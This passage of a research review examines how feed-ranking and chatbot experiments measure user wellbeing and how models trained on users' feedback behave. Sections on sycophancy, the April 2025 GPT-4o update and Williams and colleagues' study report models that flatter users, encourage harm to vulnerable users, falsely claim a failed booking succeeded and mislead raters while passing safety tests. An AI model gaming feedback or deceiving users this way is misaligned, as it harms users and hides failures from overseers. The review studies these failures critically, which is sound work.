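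Kleinberg and colleagues draw almost exactly that distinction, but it isn't obviously part of the ranking method that X published in 2026. The method uses a model based on Grok, the company's chatbot, to predict engagements with each post, then scores the post by the usual weighted sum of those predictions. This would capture regret only if people reliably behaved differently towards posts they were going to regret.

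In June 2026 Musk called for "a complete overhaul of the algorithm" that recommends posts on X, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). Nikita Bier, who runs the product, said X should show posts that preserve long-term relationships between users instead of optimising only for consumption.

### A video, an evening and a life

Someone can be satisfied with a video, with an evening of videos, or with her life, and platforms have separate surveys for each. Her answers can differ. A viewer might truthfully say that each of 80 short clips was worth her time, because each took only half a minute, and still regret the 40 minutes of sleep she lost.

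Ratings of single videos also aren't enough to determine when a feed should stop. To decide that a viewer has had enough, the system would need to estimate how one more video would affect her evening. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their question doesn't capture the session as a whole, and suggest surveying users about sessions next.

Changes to ranking have smaller measured effects on broader outcomes. Meta's survey model shifted ratings of individual videos by several percent, while the 2018 change to Facebook's feed barely changed satisfaction with the product and had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that effects on broad outcomes such as wellbeing are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move the median person to the 52nd percentile.

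A simple comparison would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people was probably large enough to detect such an effect, so its null result is fairly strong evidence that the new ranking did little for the average user's wellbeing within six months.

Comparing the two groups gives weaker evidence about the effect of ranking in general, because users who kept the old ranking still saw posts by people who were responding to the new one. Any harm or benefit that spread through posts would have reached both groups. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. For example, diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

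Platforms have had more success with narrower goals. One told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it quite difficult to increase general wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general wellbeing did not change.

### What outside researchers found

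Researchers without access to a platform's systems can compare feeds with a browser extension. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then went through the tweets in random order and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

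Users only slightly preferred the tweets Twitter selected (by 0.06 standard deviations), and for political tweets they preferred the unranked ones (by 0.18). Twitter's selection made them somewhat angrier (0.27) but also a little happier (0.12). Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so the ranking was much better at keeping people there than at showing them what they said they wanted.

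Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten or so tweets they had said they most wanted. It contained less anger, and readers felt happier. The study's design partly explains why they felt happier, because people rated their feelings and their preferences in the same sitting and probably asked for the tweets that cheered them up. The experiment also made people consider every tweet, although they would normally scroll past many. It can't show how anyone would feel after a month with such a feed.

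Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment, which lasted up to six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to one of five alternatives, which an extension displayed when they used a desktop computer. Two of the alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added news from reliable sources, one added posts that defied political stereotypes, and one added political posts likely to appeal to both parties.

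| Outcome, averaged over the five alternatives | Change compared with ordinary feeds |
|---|---|
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of users' recent experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |
| Wellbeing | No significant change |

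People became slightly less hostile to the other party but enjoyed the platforms slightly less. The drop in enjoyment came mainly from the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these posts may have displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. The version that ranked compassionate posts higher and outraged posts lower reduced hostility without a significant loss of enjoyment.

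The result for wellbeing is weak evidence about whether a feed could improve it, because none of the five was designed to. Four aimed to reduce hostility, and the fifth aimed to increase knowledge of the news. The extension also couldn't change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses.

Two other recent experiments on X focused on politics. Stray and colleagues report that Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reduced partisan hostility in ten days by moving hostile posts down the feed, and that Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found no effect on partisan hostility when they switched people between the ranked and chronological feeds. An earlier study that questioned Twitter users repeatedly during the day found that their wellbeing was briefly lower around the times they used the site. This was only an association, and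 people may turn to Twitter because they are already unhappy. But it suggests that an effect on wellbeing might be easier to detect in the hour after a session than in a survey months later.

### Are people's answers any better than their clicks?

One objection to survey-based ranking is that people describe who they would like to be. A viewer says she wants documentaries, then watches prank videos late at night. Perhaps she enjoys the pranks and only thinks she ought to enjoy documentaries. If so, a feed based on her survey answers would seem dull and a little preachy to her, and she would stop using it.

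Item surveys are less exposed to this than questions about general tastes, because they ask about a video the person has just seen. The answers in Milli and colleagues' study were also not especially high-minded, since the feed based on them had fewer hostile tweets mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection, and there were fewer tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues contrast this with Agan and colleagues' research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People's considered answers can thus be more open-minded than their clicks on one subject but not on another.

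The wording of survey questions is a bigger worry. Platform staff told the workshop that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers. On five-point scales, nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5, which is why YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also try several wordings and keep the one that supports a decision they have already made. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

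Clicks aren't a neutral standard for correcting these answers, though. Li and colleagues defend Kuaishou's survey by showing that satisfied viewers engage more than usual with the video and dissatisfied viewers less. This suggests that the answers aren't careless, but the company introduced the survey because it doubted that engagement measures satisfaction. If the two agreed perfectly, the survey would be useless. A fairer test would randomly assign people to a feed ranked by clicks or by answers, and ask them weeks later which they would rather keep. Even then, as with Carroll and colleagues' Bob, the feed might have changed what they liked. Milli and colleagues say the assumption that people and society do better under stated preferences is largely untested.

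Letting people set their own feed avoids the need for predictions, but only a few percent of users change such settings, and people's choices depend heavily on the default. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% kept the numbers hidden when that was the default.

Bier says X has built many prototypes with sliders and written prompts, but he still doubts that people can express what they want from a feed this way. He also asks whether X should override someone's choice to see no news after an earthquake or a terrorist attack. YouTube already overrides its viewers in some cases. It demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though people may report being very satisfied with them.

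## Randomised trials of chatbots and users' wellbeing

Changing what a feed shows people has had little measurable effect on their wellbeing. A chatbot might do more, because it can discuss whatever is wrong in someone's life and suggest what to do about it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this with one conversation per person. Most people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but weeks later their wellbeing was no higher than that of people who had talked to it about their hobbies.

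### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 2,302 adults, recruited in July 2025, who broadly represented the UK population. Participants answered questionnaires about their mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life, then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model widely used at the time. They answered the questionnaires again straight afterwards, and about 95% answered them again two to three weeks later.

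The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, people talked to a chatbot about a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete steps, and whether they included the person's own details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest.

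| | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much more benefit followers reported than non-followers (five-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Combined wellbeing score straight afterwards, compared with the hobby group | −0.09 | – |
| The same two to three weeks later | −0.02 | – |

The 75.6% is less striking next to the 59.5%. The chatbot made suggestions even when people only wanted to talk about hobbies, and most of them later said they had acted on one. Both figures are also self-reported, and some participants may have said yes because they thought the researchers expected it.

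At the follow-up, participants were asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who had followed the advice answered about a point higher than those who had not, and the gap was the same whether the advice concerned personal problems or hobbies. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since the question makes little sense to someone who followed no advice. A chatbot that treated a favourable answer as proof that it had eased a personal problem would often be wrong.

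Followers' wellbeing scores also improved more than non-followers', by 0.11 after personal advice and 0.17 after a hobby conversation. This doesn't show that following the advice helped, because people ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better soon.

The −0.09 compares the advice group with the hobby group, who felt better straight after their chat. The statement in the paper's summary that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people left the conversation feeling worse than when they arrived. By the follow-up, wellbeing was roughly back to its starting level, and the difference between the groups had gone.

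Neither result shows that the conversations had no effect. A return to the starting level could hide a benefit if people would otherwise have got worse. The comparison with the hobby group can't detect a benefit that both kinds of conversation share. Detecting one would require a group that didn't talk to a chatbot, and the trial had no such group.

Giving the chatbot personal details helped slightly. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than with impersonal advice. Even so, people who got personalised advice ended up with about the same wellbeing as the hobby group.

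On two screening questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety, about 6–8% of participants in each of the nine groups went from below the clinical cut-off to above it. The rates were similar across groups, so personal advice doesn't seem to have caused the deterioration. Some of it is probably chance, since each questionnaire has only two questions and a small change in one answer can move a person above the cut-off.

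Participants were paid volunteers, most of whom discussed fairly minor problems, and a filter replaced any reply it flagged as harmful. The trial therefore can't show what happens to someone in a crisis who talks to an unfiltered chatbot for hours every night. But it does give a reason to worry about such people, because more than 60% of participants followed the advice even when the stakes were high. They don't seem to have been much more careful when a mistake would have done more harm.

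### Agreeable chatbots

The hobby group shows that people can credit a chatbot with helping them when it has had no lasting effect. People may also approve of a conversation that has made their situation worse if the chatbot is *sycophantic*, meaning that it agrees with users or flatters them too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often language models are sycophantic. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the poster every time. Eleven language models, most of them now well out of date, sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

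The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with an approving or disapproving chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of approval compared with disapproval (points on a 1–7 scale) | Imagined conflicts | Own conflict |
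|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the chatbot that approved of them, though it left them less willing to mend the relationship with the other person in their conflict. When they wrote to that person, 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had approved.

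An agreeable chatbot's approval is no evidence about who was right, because it would have approved either way. Participants don't seem to have allowed for this, since they rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Cheng and colleagues also told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted replies labelled as AI less, but those replies influenced their judgment just as much.

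Whether the approving chatbot did harm depends on who was at fault. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had judged the character the participant played to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A chatbot that disapproved of everyone would push them into needless apologies and still score better on this measure.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference could come from disapproval making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but people tended to read them as approval. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not their wellbeing. Someone who feels vindicated may well be happier that night than someone who has just resolved to apologise. The experiments show that the chatbot people like more isn't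 always the one that leaves them more willing to repair a relationship, and for many people that willingness is part of being better off later.

Hall and Hart (2026) also included an ordinary chatbot in their experiment, which Lee (2026) describes in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 people picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model without special instructions.

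People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one, which suggests that users get the agreeable version by default. This fits with preference training, since people tend to rate agreement highly.

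"Learned more" is again self-reported, and nobody tested what participants had learned. Their longer replies are firmer evidence of effort, but people also write at length when defending themselves. The experiment doesn't show that any of the 438 relationships went better afterwards.

Each person in these experiments used only one chatbot, so they could not compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then said which they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

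Many of these users seem to have wanted to feel understood, which is reasonable after a bad day, so they weren't simply mistaking agreement for good advice. A helper whose goal is to comfort them that night may be right to choose the sycophantic chatbot. But nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two, and a chatbot that learns only the majority's preference will serve them badly.

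A chatbot's agreement can also change how people see themselves. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed gun control and other divisive subjects with chatbots based on GPT-4o. People who come away with a higher opinion of themselves will probably report feeling good, which would count as a benefit on a wellbeing questionnaire.

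### Apps built to improve mental health

Trials of chatbots designed for mental health have had better results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, discusses it with them and suggests an activity, such as journaling, taking a walk or complimenting a friend. In autumn 2024, they randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or join a waiting list.

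By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to about the 63rd percentile. They also did better over the six weeks on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure of how well life is going. Part of this benefit came from avoiding decline. Mindfulness, for instance, fell among students without the app but held steady among those with it.

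The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings in general. It seems to have given the students, most of whom were not ill, some calm and company. The trial would count as a failure if the goal had been to relieve distress, though students with little distress to begin with had little room to improve.

The positive results are also fragile. Cachia and colleagues tested about a dozen outcomes, and the six on which the app group did significantly better over time had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. None would remain significant after a standard correction for testing that many outcomes. Chance would not usually produce six such results in the same direction among a dozen unrelated measures, but these measures overlap, since a student who feels cheerful will probably also report more belonging. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish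 and a third owns shares in it, although others recruited the students and collected the data.

Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, had larger effects on people who were unwell. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list.

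The estimated effect of having Therabot is 3.5 points, the difference in average improvement between its users and people still waiting for it. On average, those waiting improved by more than two fifths of the amount that users saw in themselves.

Participants in both trials knew whether they had the chatbot, and they reported their own outcomes. Suppose a woman with Therabot gives herself a lower depression score than she would have on the waiting list. What the chatbot said may have helped her. She may instead have improved because she expected to, in which case the relief is real but a much simpler program might have produced it. Or she may feel the same as before and answer more hopefully, out of gratitude or because she knows what the researchers hope to find. Someone on the waiting list might answer more gloomily because she is tired of waiting.

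The 3.5 points are the sum of all these effects. They are good evidence that offering people Therabot, rather than making them wait, changes what they report, but not of how much their mood changed or how much the therapy contributed. Users' accounts of the app can't settle this either. When asked about using Flourish, 58% of the students said, unprompted, that their wellbeing had improved. Cachia and colleagues take this as support for their results, but people in the Security Institute's trial also credited the chatbot with making them feel better, even though their wellbeing was no higher at the end than at the start.

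Interviews by a clinician who doesn't know which patients got the app would help, but she would still depend on what patients told her. Giving the control group something just as promising is more effective, because both groups then have similar reasons to be hopeful. Luettgau and colleagues came close to this with the hobby conversation. Had they used a waiting list instead, they would have mistaken any benefit of chatting pleasantly to a chatbot for an effect of the advice.

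When participants know which group they are in, a finding of no effect is easier to believe than a finding of benefit. Knowing they had the app could have led Flourish users to report less depression, yet their scores were no better than those of students without it. The same reasoning applies to the SPACE trial's finding on opioids.

The trials don't show why Therabot seemed to help when the Security Institute's conversations had no lasting effect. Therabot's users were ill and had a month of treatment designed for their condition, whereas the Institute's participants were mostly well and had 20 minutes with a general-purpose model. The trials also used different comparison groups. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give depressed people a month with either Therabot or an equally friendly chatbot that offered no therapy.

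### Companions, and two weeks without AI

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship more than advice, can briefly relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI companions reduce loneliness* that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People who talked to a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. De Freitas is also the shareholder among the Flourish trial's researchers.

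Relief after each session is compatible with any long-term outcome. For example, a companion chatbot could leave a user a little lonelier each morning, cheer her up each evening, and still produce the same ratings.

Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of extended chatbot use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether they talked about personal matters. People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end and socialised less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everybody in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show how they would have fared without the chatbot.

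In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and a fifth had never used it socially.

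People who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move the median person to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also reported more support from others and met more people face to face. Two weeks after the experiment, when they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Abstaining had no significant effect on their mood or broader wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Ibrahim and colleagues also found little change in wellbeing over similar periods.

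The one-day group is a clever control because people who give up AI for an experiment may expect to feel more sociable. If only one group had abstained, this expectation alone could have produced a small difference. Both groups abstained, but participants still knew whether they had done so for a day or a fortnight, and an effect of 0.10 is small enough that different expectations in the two groups could explain it.

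Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. About 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group stood to earn $80 for abstaining and the second less than $6. If the one-day participants who left were the least lonely, abstaining would look better than it was. Adjusting for the dropout gave similar estimates, though it may not have removed all the bias.

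The loneliness result is also statistically marginal (p = 0.028). The researchers had made specific predictions about two outcomes, including loneliness, and correcting for both tests would put the result just outside the usual threshold for significance. They had planned the experiment to detect effects three times as large. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, a statistically significant estimate of that effect tends to be too high.

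Still, several measures moved in the same direction. In daily surveys, the two-week group reported more social interactions, and the gap widened over time. About 8% of the written answers mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that participants would otherwise have got from AI, while 42% described little or no change in their social lives. The benefit of stopping was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not for those who used it for more hours a day.

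The experiment included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so its results may not apply to those who depend on it most. It also does not contradict the trials in which chatbots reduced loneliness. Sunnie encourages students to contact other people, and a companion chatbot talks to someone who might otherwise be alone. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, mostly took away a tool for practical tasks, which gave participants more reason to ask other people for help.

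This possible downside of using AI would be very hard to detect from users' ratings. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning her mother may be completely satisfied with the recipe, and no log will show that she would otherwise have called.

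## Training models on users' reactions and later outcomes

When a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, the chatbot also learns any mistakes in those ratings. Developers like thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks because they are free and come from the people the chatbot is supposed to help. But a chatbot can also get a thumbs-up through *feedback gaming*, which means influencing the user who gives the rating, for example by flattering her or hiding a failure.

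### Approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. The model talked with simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst, then repeated the process with the new version.

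In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and approved if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users reacted badly when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

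These users rewarded bad help because the researchers had designed them to, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded bad help. Each user came with a short description suggesting that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the rest made their own decisions. The trained model encouraged harm among the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

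A developer could easily miss such narrowly targeted harm. If 2% of conversations were with vulnerable users and all of those went wrong, someone who read 50 conversations at random would still have a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Training on paid raters' judgments carries less of this risk because the model usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But chatbot users tell the model about themselves, and those seeking emotional support tell it a great deal, so it can learn to tailor its tricks to each user.

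Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having a second model veto harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying but left it steering users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

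The researchers also asked a trained model to reason in writing before it replied, but this did not prevent harmful advice. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified the advice as good for the user.

Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. All these models are now old, and the experiments involved no real users. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues found that preference training could teach models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. This behaviour is milder than encouraging someone to take drugs, but this study used real people. The next year, a company ran into a related problem with a model it had already released.

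### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company said it believed that these changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

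OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. The company gives a promising new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of replies, and how much they use it. A model that has learned to get approving clicks by flattery will probably get them in this trial too. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because of good results with users. The testers' unease was closer to a held-out measure, meaning one that isn't used in training.

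The episode shows that this can happen in a real product, but not how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and called its explanation an early assessment. It also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In emotional support, though, a user may give a thumbs-down to advice that was right but unwelcome.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but not if the chatbot makes people easier to satisfy, which is the flaw Hibbard found in his own proposal in 2012.

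### Emotion scores as a reward

Other researchers reward the model for improving how a simulated user feels. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) give each simulated user a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model, the simulator writes down the user's thoughts, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and answers. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

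Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with the 79.9 scored by a 2025 version of GPT-4o. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" and "deterministic". In mathematics, a reward is verifiable because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. A simulated user's emotion score has no correct value to compare it with, so at most we can verify that it follows from the simulator's written reasoning about its character and the conversation.

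A deterministic score is the same every time for the same conversation. Suppose 100 real people receive the same consoling reply, and 60 feel better while 40 feel patronised. A simulator that scores the reply at 80 every time is consistent but wrong about the 40 who felt patronised, and running it again won't reveal the error. Consistency can make the problem worse, because a phrase that the simulator overrates will get the same undeserved reward in every round of training.

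Such a score is evidence about feelings only to the extent that it predicts what real people report, and language models have so far predicted this only moderately well. Wang and colleagues say that the score correlates strongly with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. This suggests that it measures how empathetic the replies are, but a person can recognise empathy without feeling any better. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to.

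In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with one simulator and tested them with another. Their simulated user has two scores from 0 to 100, one for trust and one for anger, sadness or defensiveness, depending on the scenario. After each reply, the simulator changes each score by up to 8 points, or 10 in extreme cases. A generic acknowledgement is worth 1 or 2 points, and a reply that deals with the user's actual concern is worth 3 to 5.

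Each scenario defines a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure, which count as 0, +1 and −1. Suppose a customer starts with anger at 75 and trust at 15, and a good outcome would be anger at 30 and trust at 50 (these numbers are also invented). If she ends with anger at 57 and trust at 43, her anger has fallen by 18 of the 45 points needed for the good outcome, or 0.4, and her trust has risen by 28 of 35, or 0.8. The conversation's score is the average, 0.6.

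*EIBench* also has an explicit rule for ending a conversation. The simulator continues unless the matter has reached a stable resolution after several on-target replies, or the two sides are just exchanging empty pleasantries. In training, a conversation can last at most eight turns.

The simulated user decides when the conversation is finished. The helper keeps replying until then, and the score doesn't penalise length in itself. A model could therefore become very good at comforting people without learning when to stop. This matters with real users because someone in distress may keep talking for as long as the chatbot answers.

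An 8-billion-parameter model improved from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale from −100 to +100, under the simulator used to train it. It improved from −23.7 to +16.6 under a different company's simulator, so about nine tenths of the gain carried over. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of one simulator. But each simulator favoured its own model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second of 15 models when it was the simulator and tenth when Qwen3-Max was.

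The two simulators may also share mistakes. Zhu and colleagues had 42 people play the user, talk with two models at once and choose the better one. They made 4,416 comparisons in total. The human ranking correlated at 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the other's, but people put Gemini 3 Flash second, while the simulators put it eighth and tenth. The comparisons did not include the newly trained models, and the participants were acting out problems that were not their own. Zhu and colleagues also call the reward signal noisy.

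In one of their examples, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, when the limit is 14 days. The original model keeps repeating the rule and gets an emotion score of −0.81. The trained model asks what went wrong, promises to report the missing feature and offers a credit, and scores +0.38. The second conversation is much better, but its score would have been the same if the credit had never arrived.

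### Showing raters what happened next

A rater who knew whether the credit had arrived could take that into account. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on ratings from users who knew the outcome. The chatbot sees a table of product features, which the user can learn about only by asking. In ordinary training, she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so the chatbot gets a higher rating if it falsely tells her that a television has 8K resolution. When the rating is delayed, she decides what to buy, a second model simulates the outcome, and she rates the conversation after learning whether the television had what she needed.

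Language models simulated the raters during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, each of whom used one to shop for a product with an assigned feature.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
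| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. These results are stronger evidence than the experiments with simulated users alone, because real people believed the first chatbot's claims and changed their minds when they learned the truth. However, they weren't shopping for themselves, and the answers they received were written in advance.

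The method relies on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot says. Raising a shopper's hopes for a television, for example, doesn't change its resolution. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot can't gain by encouraging them.

This would be much harder in emotional support, where the conversation itself is the help. To simulate how someone feels a week after talking about her breakup, the simulator needs the chatbot's replies as input. The same warm phrases that sway an immediate rater could then bias its prediction, which would be an invented feeling with no product table to check it against. The method is better suited to practical questions in these conversations, such as whether a helpline the chatbot recommended exists.

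### Learning from what users type next

Real users also say what happened next, often without being asked. They may report that the code crashed or that the email sounds too stiff. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on these messages without ratings.

After the user responds, the model goes back over its earlier reply and calculates how probable each word would have been if it had known what she was about to say. The training signal for a word is

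log (probability knowing her next message / probability without it)

Suppose a user asked for a yes or no, got a full sentence, and complained. If an unnecessary word had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and 0.1 after it, the signal is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely in future.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained feedback. Most scores on standard tests rose, usually by a small amount. One model's win rate on a general test rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on randomly selected conversations produced smaller gains, and that model's score on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly. None of the tests measured how users felt.

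The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. Such fast learning could go wrong in emotional support. If a user writes "stop telling me to call my sister", the model will learn to stop, whether or not the user needs to hear it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method moves the model towards whatever the user wants. That is the right target only on a desire-based view of wellbeing. The researchers also warn that the method can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

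A model trained on users' reactions learns little from users who give no useful feedback. An unrelated next message produces a signal close to zero, or occasionally a slightly positive one. A user who gives up and closes the window produces no signal.

### When learning from reactions decays

Even a user who is giving up may say thank you. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from such reactions every night. Two very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, worked for simulated users by day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran this 127 times with various judges, for up to a year.

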